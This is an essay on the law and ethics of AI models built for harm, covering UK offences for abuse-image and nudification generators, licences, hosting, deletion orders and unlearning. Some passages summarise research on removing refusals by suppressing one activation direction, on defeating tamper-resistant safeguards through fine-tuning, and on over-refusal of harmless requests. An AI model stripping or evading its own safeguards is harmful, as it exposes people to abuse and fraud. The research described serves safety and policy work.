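A rule can restrict an AI model because of its original purpose, its abilities, or its use. If someone converts a model built for harm, a rule about use permits the conversion as long as the new use is harmless, and a rule about ability permits it if the conversion removes the dangerous ability. A rule about purpose may still apply afterwards, because further training cannot change why someone made the original.

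In 2026 the UK passed laws creating two criminal offences that depend on purpose, one covering generators of child sexual abuse images and the other generators of fake intimate images. The two offences treat conversion very differently.

### A UK offence that includes possession

Sexual images of children are illegal in the UK whether or not AI produced them, but the law did not cover the models used to make them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders further train ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for such material online, found a page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

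Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, which seems broad enough to include a set of weights, an adapter or a website that runs a model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence covers British citizens and companies acting abroad, and a director who consents to a company's offence is also guilty.

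A model is not illegal merely because it can produce illegal images. Many general image generators could do so if their safeguards failed, but nobody made them for that purpose. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. That is the government's view, and it does not bind the courts. Section 72 does not specify how a court should decide what something was made for. A case against someone who strips the safety filters from an image model and advertises it as suitable for anything would be harder to decide than one against someone who trains it on abuse images.

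Section 72 did not take effect when the Act became law, because section 255 lets a minister set the start date for most provisions by regulations. In late August 2026, the official text still listed section 72 as not in force, along with the matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The government has since started other parts of the Act, including new offences on possessing certain pornographic images, which began on 6 November according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). Section 72 may also have started since August, so anyone who holds such a model would need to check its current status.

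### The defences

The person charged has to prove any of these defences:

| Defence | Acts it covers | Could it help someone converting a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Received the thing without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time | Possession | Not if they asked for the model |
| Did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect | Possession and supply | Only until they learn of its origin |
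| Acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings | All | Perhaps, if they are building a detector |
| Acted for one of the intelligence agencies as a member of it | All | Only for agency members |
| Worked for or assisted Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety work | All | Only for Ofcom and its helpers |

The defence of ignorance might protect a developer who bought weights from a dishonest seller. But if a lineage test linked those weights to a known abuse generator, the developer would have cause to suspect their origin, and the defence would no longer cover keeping them.

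The crime-prevention defence is the most promising for a legitimate project. Grover's detector worked best when it started from the generator's own weights, so investigators might have a good reason to build a detector of synthetic abuse images from the model that makes them. The wording doesn't limit this defence to the police, so a child-protection charity could try to rely on it. However, the charity would have to prove its purpose after being charged, a serious risk for a research project. The defence would be much harder to use for a conversion unrelated to crime, such as turning the model into an ordinary portrait generator.

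Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has no general defence of having a legitimate reason. The same Act allows that defence for possessing a pornographic image of strangulation and, in Scotland, for possessing written advice on creating child abuse images. The older offence of possessing an indecent photograph of a child has a similar defence. A researcher could therefore have a defence for holding an illegal image but none for holding the model that produced it. A court might well conclude that Parliament left the defence out of section 72 on purpose.

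### Permission to test

The government created a separate route for people who test AI models. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), a speaker explained that testers could face prosecution if a model produced illegal images during a test, which gives developers a reason not to check whether their models can produce them.

The solution was to let ministers authorise people to test technology such as AI models for prohibited material without committing an offence, according to the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The minister must set the rules in regulations, and Parliament must approve them in draft first. The *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) says the power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The factsheet adds that ministers could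 use it to let suitable organisations possess abuse-image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the models can do.

Unlike the defences in section 72, this requires an organisation to get permission before it starts. The organisation would therefore know in advance whether its work was allowed, but a small research group without permission would not benefit.

An authorisation to test a model probably would not cover converting it. Checking whether realignment had removed the model's harmful behaviour looks like testing, but training it for a new purpose and then selling it does not. A developer would need regulations or an authorisation that clearly covered that training and sale.

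### Is a converted model still "made" for abuse?

Suppose a charity lawfully obtains an abuse-image generator and turns it into a detector that can only label pictures. Section 72 does not specify whether the detector still counts as a thing "made or adapted" for creating abuse images. The interpretations below are untested.

On a strict reading, weights made for abuse still count as made for abuse after later training. Britain's law on offensive weapons, the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, uses very similar words. It covers any article "made or adapted for use for causing injury", and courts treat an article made for that purpose as an offensive weapon whatever its carrier intended. A kitchen knife is different because its maker meant it for cooking.

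On a more generous reading, the detector is a new thing that the charity made for a new use. The word "adapted" supports this reading, since it shows that changing a thing can change its legal status. If training can make an innocent model illegal, it seems odd that training could never do the reverse. But the wording of section 72 is "made or adapted", so a prosecutor could argue that the original purpose alone is enough.

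The generous reading is more plausible if the converted model can no longer produce images. It is much weaker if someone could restore that ability by attaching the old output layers, because the weights would then still help people create abuse images. Parliament addressed the same problem for guns in the Firearms (Amendment) Act 1988, which presumes that a gun is no longer a firearm once an approved body has marked it and certified that it cannot fire. Section 72 has no equivalent for AI models, and the technical tests for one would be difficult to write because bad behaviour can survive realignment and appear only in response to particular prompts.

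Whether reuse is lawful may also depend on its form. If the harmful training is in a separate adapter, a developer can delete the adapter and keep the base model, which nobody made for abuse. Reusing only a general architecture should be lawful for the same reason. Distillation produces new weights, but the developer would need access to the harmful model, and generating illegal images to train the new one would usually be a crime in itself.

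Even if the converted model is lawful, the developer may have committed an offence by obtaining the original. A generous reading of the law does not remove this risk, because the original was still an abuse-image generator when the developer obtained it. For a private developer, this risk is a bigger obstacle than the legal status of the converted model.

### Generators of fake intimate images

Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply anything for use as a "nudification" tool, which turns an ordinary picture of someone into a fake intimate one.

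| | Section 72 | Section 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Images covered | Child sexual abuse images | Fake intimate images |
| Is possession alone an offence? | Yes | No |
| Test of purpose | Not specified | What a reasonable person would think |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps? | No | Yes |
| Maximum prison sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

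Under section 99, a person makes or supplies a thing for the banned use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. A "for research only" notice does not protect a seller whose website is full of advertisements for undressing people. A genuine researcher can likewise point to the project's design, users and safeguards.

The wording also makes conversion easier. Section 72 applies to possessing a thing that somebody "made or adapted" for abuse, perhaps years earlier, while section 99 applies to the accused's own act of making, adapting or supplying something *for use* as a generator. A developer who downloads a nudification model and turns it into a detector of fake images does not appear to commit the section 99 offence, because downloading the model is only possession and the developer is adapting it for a different use. This reading is untested too, and whoever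 supplies the original model to the developer is in a weaker position.

If the converted model could still produce fake intimate images, its supplier might need the reasonable-steps defence. The supplier would have to prove that they took *all* reasonable steps to prevent the model's use on people who had not consented. That would be hard to prove for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove many of its safeguards. A court would have to decide whether a supplier who published the weights could have taken every reasonable step. Offering the converted model only through an online service would be safer, since the supplier could block requests and watch for misuse.

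Consent is part of this defence but not of the offence, so a tool designed for adults who want fake intimate pictures of themselves still falls within the offence. To use the defence, the maker has to show that the tool could not easily be used against other people.

The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police non-statutory guidance on the offence. Courts will have to decide the difficult cases. The law may also expand. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), published on 2 December, asks for evidence about other kinds of online image abuse, including altered pictures that need not be intimate.

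### The EU and Minnesota

The EU's ban on nudification systems began to apply on the same day, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

The AI Act mostly regulates products. Its older bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but not to merely having the weights on a computer. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If courts read the new ban in the same way, a European researcher could keep a nudification model and work on converting it without breaking the Act, although national criminal law might still forbid possession of some models. The developer of a converted product would mainly need to show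 what the product does when it goes on sale. Publishing a banned system under an open-source licence does not avoid the ban, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover banned practices.

Minnesota has its own law, which faces a challenge on free-speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's weights may not deserve the same protection, since even an expert learns little by reading billions of numbers. The court also accepted that whether the government may regulate code depends partly on what the code does. A law aimed at a tool's function should therefore be easier to defend than one aimed at the ideas or information in it, but a court could still find the law too broad if it also restricted many lawful images.

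### What a host has to do

Both UK offences have exemptions for websites that unknowingly host an illegal model for a user. Under sections 72 and 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the host commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and promptly removed it or disabled access on finding out. Neither exemption covers a model that the host uploads itself.

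This leaves a host with less choice than Hugging Face had over GPT-4chan. Once a host knows that a file is an abuse-image generator, it loses the hosting exemption if it keeps supplying the file, even if only to approved researchers. It would then need one of the other defences or an official authorisation.

The exemption depends on what the host knows, so these two sections do not in themselves require it to search for illegal models. A host that examines uploads carefully is more likely to learn something that forces it to act, while one that never looks may stay protected until somebody complains. Reports from researchers and charities therefore matter, because a host that receives one can no longer say it did not know.

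### Licences that restrict use

Before these laws, developers tried to control harmful uses through licences. Stability AI and its partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence. The licence lets people use and modify the model but forbids certain uses, including exploiting children and harassing people. Anyone who shares a modified version must include the same restrictions.

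Such a licence restricts what people do with a model, so a developer could convert a derivative built for abuse to a permitted use. But the person who built the derivative broke the licence, and it is unclear whether someone who received the weights from that person has any right to use them. A careful developer would start from the original model or ask its maker for permission.

Some licences do not restrict use. GPT-J's developers released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not list forbidden purposes, so Kilcher did not breach it by training the model on hateful posts.

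Restrictions also tend to disappear as people modify models. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face drift towards more permissive terms, often in violation of the parent model's licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of the cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive terms by choosing a permissive licence for the application.

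Many developers who leave out a parent model's restrictions probably chose a familiar licence without checking the parent's, and meant no harm. Whatever the developer's intent, the next user sees a permissive licence and has no reason to suspect that the original maker banned certain uses. The mistake is harder to notice because Hugging Face's "base model" field is optional.

Licences are also hard to enforce. They usually depend on copyright, which may not protect a model's weights because a training program calculates them and no person chooses them. Without copyright, the maker may have a claim only against people who agreed to the licence as a contract. People who make abuse images already risk prison, so a lawsuit is unlikely to deter them. Use restrictions have more influence on companies, which have lawyers and something to lose in a lawsuit.

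### Hosting models that no longer refuse

Hosting sites can act faster than courts and without proving that anyone broke the law. They can also consider a model's origin as well as its use, as Hugging Face's policy allows. But a ban on one site does not apply to others. The image-model site Civitai banned models made to depict real people in 2025, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025).

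Models with their refusals removed are a harder problem for hosts. These are usually general chat models that someone has changed to answer requests the original would decline. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model, refusal depended largely on one direction in its internal activity, and suppressing that direction stopped most refusals with little effect on the model's knowledge or other abilities.

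There are good reasons to host such models. A company that moderates online content may need a model that will discuss abuse without refusing, and security researchers have a similar need. Ordinary chat models can also refuse harmless requests. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues found that Llama 2 often declined safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A ban also would not stop a skilled person from removing a model's refusals, since this is fairly easy.

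That last argument has the same weakness as Kilcher's defence of GPT-4chan. If removing refusals is easy, a moderation company or a university can do it privately, so public hosting mainly helps people who lack the skill. Some of them are merely curious or are annoyed by needless refusals, but others want help with fraud or harassment. The host cannot tell from a download request which group a person belongs to.

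A rule that allowed or banned all uncensored models would ignore differences in what they can do. A small model that writes insults on request adds little to what a malicious person can already do. A highly capable model that will help anyone with a dangerous laboratory technique is a much greater risk, and refusals may be the main safeguard against harmful use of its knowledge. Hosts could reasonably leave the first kind open and require users of the second to identify themselves and explain their work, as frzr-labs does for Yotsuba. They should also test a model's abilities before deciding, because the label "uncensored" doesn't indicate what it can do.

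### Why nobody can recall released weights

A host that removes a model cannot remove the copies on other people's computers. Weights are ordinary files that work without an internet connection, so the maker cannot switch them off or see who is using them. Copies of GPT-4chan, for example, still existed after Hugging Face blocked the model. A court or regulator that orders a model deleted can likewise reach only the people it can identify and compel.

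Restrictions are therefore most effective before release, but restricting release also affects everyone with a legitimate use. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered this trade-off in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency recommended that the government not restrict open weights at that time, but collect and evaluate evidence about risks and be ready to act if the evidence justified restrictions.

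The agency focused on marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights make possible beyond what people could do with closed models or other existing technology. This is a sensible test for a general model, which has many valuable uses. It leads to a different conclusion for a model whose main purpose is abuse, because releasing one has so little benefit that even a modest added risk outweighs it. The report was about general models and gives little support for publishing a specialised abuse generator.

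In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the executive order that had led to the report. That July its AI Action Plan went further than the agency had by encouraging developers to publish open-weight models. US criminal law still applies to people who use open models to commit crimes.

### Training models to resist harmful changes

Developers have also tried to make released weights difficult to misuse. Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models were an early attempt to make pre-training useless for harmful tasks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) later trained language models against simulated attacks in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, so that their safeguards would survive hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found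 that small changes to how they ran an attack could defeat them. These methods can make misuse harder, but a developer who publishes weights should assume that a determined person will eventually get past them. They could also hinder legitimate reuse, since someone who builds a harmful model could in principle use the same techniques to make it resist realignment.

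## Should a model with an unlawful or harmful origin be destroyed?

A model deletion order is a legal order to destroy a model, usually because the company that trained it collected the data illegally. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, the remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their gains. A deletion order binds only the company that receives it, unlike a criminal ban on possession.

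The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, issued the first order for algorithmic disgorgement, the forced destruction of a model, in 2019. By early 2025 it had used the remedy in at least nine more cases, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025). Most of the companies sold ordinary products, such as photo storage and a weight-loss programme for children. The cases matter for models built for harm because they have led lawyers to ask when a model's origin justifies destroying it. The answer may differ between an image generator that an offender trained on child abuse images and a language model trained on hateful posts.

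### Three orders and what they covered

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used an app to collect information about more than 50 million Facebook users. It told people that the app would not record identifying information, but the app recorded their Facebook IDs. The company reportedly used the information to build psychological profiles of voters. In 2019 the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came from the data "in whole or in part". Cambridge Analytica did not contest the order, but it had already shut down, so the order may have destroyed very little.

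Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and it used some customers' photos to develop its own face-recognition software. The feature was on by default, and most customers could not turn it off until April 2019, although Everalbum's website implied that it stayed off unless a customer turned it on. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without consent, along with any models it had developed using customers' facial data. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, considered deleting the models as significant as the new rules on consent.

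The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Another false match linked a Black woman to a picture that Rite Aid's records described as a white woman with blonde hair. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that banned the company from using face recognition for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures it had collected for the system and any models derived from them, and tell other companies that had received the pictures to do the same.

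The FTC accused Rite Aid of using the system unfairly, not of collecting the pictures unlawfully. Yet the order covered the model that had made the false matches, which came from an outside supplier, only if someone had trained that model on Rite Aid's pictures.

The words "in whole or in part" are broad. If a company fine-tunes a new model from one it trained on unlawful data, the new model's weights also come partly from that data, and a lineage test could show the connection. But somebody who downloaded the weights before the order is not a party to it. Lee notes that it is unclear what would happen if a company that Rite Aid contacted refused to delete its models.

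The FTC's legal basis for ordering model deletion is also uncertain. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, traced it to the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use one of its main powers to make companies hand over past profits. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) found that no court had yet ruled on model deletion. Every FTC deletion order had come from a settlement or, in Cambridge Analytica's case, had gone unopposed. According to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in the law journal Jotwell, Wilf-Townsend thinks the remedy could survive the 2021 ruling because it controls what a company does in future and does not take its money.

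Regulators elsewhere have adopted the idea. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model built with data on about 40 million people who had not properly consented. The EU's data-protection authorities have said their powers may include ordering a company to erase a model.

### Unlawful data and harmful use

Lee argues that the term "algorithmic disgorgement" covers two different remedies. One is destroying a model because its training data was obtained unlawfully. The other is destroying a model because its use harms people, even if it was trained lawfully.

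Orders to destroy models trained on unlawful data follow the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. Suppose an employee steals $100,000 and buys a building that is later worth $150,000. The employer may be able to claim the whole building, even though it is worth more than the stolen money. The aim is to deter theft by making it worthless to the thief. Similarly, a company that trains a model on stolen data still has a valuable model after it deletes the data.

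Deletion orders based on harmful use resemble product recalls. Carmakers began recalling vehicles with Takata airbags before anyone knew why the airbags were bursting, because the danger to drivers was reason enough. A recall requires a pattern of failures in normal use, and regulators can choose a warning or a repair if that would solve the problem. Lee knew of no deletion order based purely on harmful use, but offered Amazon's recruitment tool as a plausible candidate. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers corrected that but could not be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways, and the company abandoned it.

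If a charity turns an abuse-image generator into a detector that cannot produce pictures, it largely removes the argument for destroying the model because of harmful use. The argument based on unlawful data still applies, because the detector's weights come from images that nobody was allowed to have.

GPT-4chan, by contrast, was trained on data that was already public, so the posts' hateful content would not by itself justify a data-based order. A use-based order would need evidence of harm from the model, and restricting access might be enough to prevent that harm. Under either principle, a bad purpose alone is not sufficient reason to destroy a model.

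### Who pays when a model is destroyed?

Lee mainly objects that deletion often punishes the wrong people. Rite Aid did not develop AI models, so it would have lost almost nothing if any models built from its pictures were deleted. Suppose instead that a data broker collects photos illegally and sells them to a developer, falsely promising that they are legal. A deletion order would destroy the developer's model, but the broker might keep the money from the sale.

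Other companies may depend on the model too. If a recruitment tool built on a large language model discriminates against women, destroying the model would also disable an email summariser that uses the same model and has harmed nobody. The law normally imposes much lighter obligations on someone who innocently receives the proceeds of a wrong than on the wrongdoer. Even so, Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is outrageous or the potential harm is very great.

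These objections are weaker for a model that somebody fine-tuned to produce abuse images. Its maker is usually the wrongdoer, it has few innocent users, and destroying it leaves the general model it started from intact. But the objections become strong again when a few abuse images get into a general model's training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion web images, contained more than 1,000 links to confirmed child abuse images, or about one in every six million. Developers had used the list to train Stable Diffusion.

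Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data is enough to require a model's destruction. The rule doesn't consider whether the data made the model more valuable or more harmful, whether the company knew about it, or how the model's value compares with the damage done. In private lawsuits, a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset, which would pressure it to settle even a weak case.

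He proposes that courts first consider how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, then how blameworthy the company was, who would suffer from deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Jotwell's reviewer objects that the valuation would be difficult and could remove one of deletion's main advantages. Privacy violations are hard to price, and deletion lets a regulator act without pricing them.

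The comparisons that researchers use to test harmful data could help here. A court could ask for a second model trained without the disputed data and calculate

share of value from the data = (value with it − value without it) ÷ value with it

However, the result depends on what counts as value. HateBERT scored 76.5 at detecting abusive tweets and BERT scored 72.7, so the extra Reddit training accounts for only about 5% of HateBERT's score. But BERT is free, so a developer would choose HateBERT only for the improvement, and the disputed data would account for all of that added value.

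Lee makes a similar point about CoCounsel, a legal assistant that its developer made by fine-tuning GPT-4 on about 30,000 legal questions. Those questions were a tiny part of the data but probably the main reason lawyers would pay for the product. Shakespeare's works may contribute almost nothing to what people use GPT-4 for, so even if using them had been unlawful, deleting the whole model would be hard to justify. This test would usually favour destroying an abuse generator, whose appeal to offenders comes from the abuse images it was trained on, but not a general image model trained on a few such images among billions of others.

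### The case for destroying it anyway

If a company can keep an unlawfully trained model by cleaning it afterwards, it has little reason to obey the law when training it. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* that later repairs cannot remove a developer's legal liability. They focus mainly on copyright.

They start with a generous assumption. Suppose a developer alters a model so successfully that, for every prompt x and every answer y,

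P*(y | x) = P(y | x; retrained model)

where P* is the altered model's probability of giving that answer, and the retrained model has never seen the disputed data. Many engineers would say that the problem was now solved. Utsunomiya and colleagues reply that the developer broke the law when it copied the data, and nothing it does later can change that. A thief who returns stolen goods may get a lighter sentence, but still committed theft.

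They also argue that the weights themselves may be an unlawful copy. US law treats something stored in a lasting form as a copy if a person can recover the work from it, with a machine if necessary. Weights are lasting files, and researchers have extracted training text from some models. Filtering a model's output does not remove the text from its weights. A developer could also be liable for breaking a website's terms or a data licence, even if copyright law allowed the training.

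This is a strong argument against treating a filter as a legal defence, but a weaker one for destroying models. If nothing can undo a completed wrong, deleting the model can't either. The thief comparison supports punishment or compensation at least as well as it supports destruction. The argument about copies also fits badly with the opening assumption. If the altered model answers every prompt exactly as a clean one would, nobody can recover the work by prompting it, though the weights might still contain a detectable trace.

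Courts also disagree about whether a model trained on copyrighted work without permission infringes copyright. Utsunomiya and colleagues treat unauthorised training as infringement and cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case. The judge refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books but held that training the company's models was fair use. In November 2025, England's High Court held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store its training images. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce almost exactly.

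Much of this disagreement is irrelevant to abuse images, because nobody can claim fair use of them and possessing them was a crime before any training began. Whether the weights contain copies still matters, because keeping a generator that can recreate a picture of a real victim is close to keeping the picture.

### OkCupid, Clarifai and a change at the FTC

The FTC now seems less willing to demand deletion. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletion orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that such orders were common under the agency's previous chair, Lina Khan, but that a recent $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion.

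On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. In 2014, OkCupid had violated its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai used the photos to train face-recognition models. The announced terms forbid OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but do not require anyone to delete photos or models.

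The published settlement did not order Clarifai to delete the data or the models, but Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports these dates and adds that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. On the available evidence, the deletion was voluntary, though pressure from the agency or from Congress may have prompted it. The certificate shows that Clarifai had dealings with the FTC about the data.

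The case shows that deleting models late may achieve little. Clarifai had received the photos about twelve years earlier, and it did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The deletion does not affect any profit Clarifai made from the models in that time. OkCupid, which broke its promise to users, lost no model and paid no fine, because the FTC had no power to impose a penalty for the violations it alleged. In cases like this, a settlement that does not require deletion does little more than commit the company to obey the law.

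### Retraining and unlearning

A developer could instead retrain the model without the unlawful data. This is easy if the data was added during fine-tuning, because the developer can go back to the base model. If the data was part of pre-training, the developer would have to pay for that whole stage again.

Some developers could prepare for having to remove unlawful data. In a method called SISA, the developer divides the training data into separate groups, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers. With 20 groups, removing material from one means retraining about one twentieth of the system. But each small model learns from less data, which can make it less accurate. And if the unlawful material is spread across every group, the developer would have to retrain the whole system.

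Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a finished model. In one common form, the developer trains the model to predict the unwanted data badly while continuing to predict other data well. The training minimises

loss on data to keep − λ × loss on data to remove

where λ sets how strongly the model should forget. Lee likes this idea for models with a small amount of unlawful data, since it would take away what the wrongdoer gained and let innocent users keep the rest.

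Unlearning may hide information without removing it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several unlearning methods by fine-tuning the altered models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then asking about others that could not be worked out from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on those other facts, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

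Even perfect unlearning might not satisfy a court order. An order to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with certain data covers a model because of how it was made, and unlearning does not change that. A regulator would also have trouble checking the result, because a model that no longer reveals something in tests may still contain it. To comply by unlearning, a company would need an order that specifically allowed it and stated how to test it.

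Most unlearning methods need the data that the model is supposed to forget, but a developer cannot lawfully keep abuse images, so an authorised body would have to do the unlearning or supervise it. Hateful posts do not raise this legal problem, but a model that had truly forgotten hateful language would be useless for detecting it.

### Custody and compensation

The theft example also gives a reason not to destroy everything that came from a wrong. An employer who recovers a building bought with stolen money doesn't demolish it. Similarly, the principle that wrongdoers should not profit requires taking the model away from them, but someone else could keep it.

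A university or public agency could hold the weights and let approved researchers run tests without downloading them. This would suit a hateful language model that is hard to replace, and the access rules for Yotsuba already partly follow this approach. Keeping an abuse-image generator would be harder to justify, except as evidence or for building detectors. The police and a few authorised charities already keep known abuse images for these purposes, so they could hold the models too. They would need legal authority, strict security and a date for deciding whether they still needed the weights.

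The case for keeping the model would be much less convincing if the original developer had custody, because the company could call its product a research model and wait for the controversy to pass. The wrongdoer should not decide whether a model is too useful to destroy.

Compensation keeps the model in use but makes the developer pay. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each pirated book, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to delete any models. Money is a reasonable remedy for lost royalties, but for a model trained on abuse images it could look like a fee for using pictures to which no child could have consented. Survivors may need and deserve the money, but paying them should not entitle the developer to keep the generator.

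When a model is trained on hateful posts, it is unclear whom the developer should pay. The people who wrote the posts may have privacy or copyright claims, but most of the people the posts insult cannot show a separate loss. Funding support for targeted groups, or giving them a free detector, might do more good than calculating thousands of tiny payments.

### Is it wrong to benefit from a past wrong?

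Doctors have faced a similar question about whether to use the results of Nazi experiments. In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp put prisoners in ice water to study how people freeze and how to revive them. At least 80 prisoners died. In the 1980s Robert Pozos, an American physiologist who studied hypothermia, wanted to use the results because no ethical researcher could cool volunteers to such low temperatures. Critics replied that using the results would again treat the prisoners as mere material for research.

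The argument for using such results is that they might save lives, and refusing to use them cannot help the dead. The argument against is that using them, even if it causes no new harm, may make a researcher complicit by treating murder as an ordinary source of data. It may also encourage others to think that people will forgive a terrible method if it produces something useful. In 1988 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped its staff from using data from Nazi experiments on the poison gas phosgene, after some of the agency's scientists objected.

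The dispute about the Dachau results was partly about whether they were scientifically sound. In 1990 Robert Berger, a surgeon and Holocaust survivor, examined the surviving records for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He found poor methods, contradictions and signs of fabrication, and concluded that the results were unreliable. If he was right, there was no life-saving benefit to weigh against the wrong.

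The same check should come first for a model. GPT-4chan would fail it on the evidence Kilcher gave, and HateBERT would pass for some detection tasks. An abuse-image generator might pass as the starting point for a detector, but not for making ordinary portraits, because many lawful models can make those.

The argument about encouragement also applies differently to the two models. People don't post abuse on 4chan so that researchers can train detectors on it, so using the posts is unlikely to produce more of them. But people do buy abuse images, and offenders sell models made from them. If a company could clean such a model and sell it lawfully, people might start supplying models for that purpose. An investigator who seizes a generator without paying for it creates much less incentive to supply more.

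Complicity is harder to judge because it depends on what a use expresses as well as what it causes. Using hateful posts to build a detector that protects the people they attack opposes the posts' purpose, while using them to build a chatbot for entertainment does not, even if its users are informed adults. Similarly, using an abuse-image generator to find offenders can be a way to side with the victims, but using it to save money on a commercial image model treats the abuse as a convenient source of data.

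Victims' wishes should also count, although victims may disagree with one another. Surgeons have long used an anatomical atlas by Eduard Pernkopf, an Austrian Nazi whose artists drew the bodies of people the regime had executed. In 2017 Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor, wrote the Vienna Protocol, which gives guidance on such material. It allows surgeons to consult the drawings to help patients if they disclose where the drawings came from. This treats remembering the victims as a condition of use, which secret reuse cannot meet.

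Most victims of the Nazi experiments can no longer be asked for their consent, but many people in abuse images are alive. Some survivors say that the circulation of their pictures continues to injure them. A model that can reproduce a survivor's face may prolong that injury, which a table of body temperatures does not. One survivor might support using the model to catch offenders while another wants every trace destroyed, and neither can consent for the other. Investigators also cannot identify every child. Without consent, the safest rule is to keep such a model only for work that protects victims, and to destroy it when that work ends.

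Hateful posts usually target whole groups, so nobody can give or refuse consent for everyone they hurt. A developer can still consult organisations that represent those groups about what the model should do and who should have access. The developer should give their objections particular weight if the posts name private individuals, because the model might repeat personal details as well as insults.

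The comparison with Nazi data has two further limits. Unlike a record of experimental results, a model can follow a user's instructions and produce new abuse. A developer who keeps an unlawful model may also earn money from it for years, whereas the Dachau doctors gained nothing from later scientists' citations. Both differences make the case for destroying some models stronger than it was for the Dachau data.

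The Dachau results came from killing people, but researchers can, without harming anyone, collect existing hateful posts to train a language model. It is reasonable to object to how somebody releases or uses that model without treating its training as comparable to torture.

The decision should also depend on how easily the model can be replaced. The results of the Dachau experiments seemed irreplaceable because no one could ethically repeat the work. A small toxic language model is easy to replace, so destroying one would usually do little harm to research. That is a good reason for a host or developer to delete a hateful model that nobody is using responsibly, but a poor reason for a court to order the destruction of one that works well as a detector.
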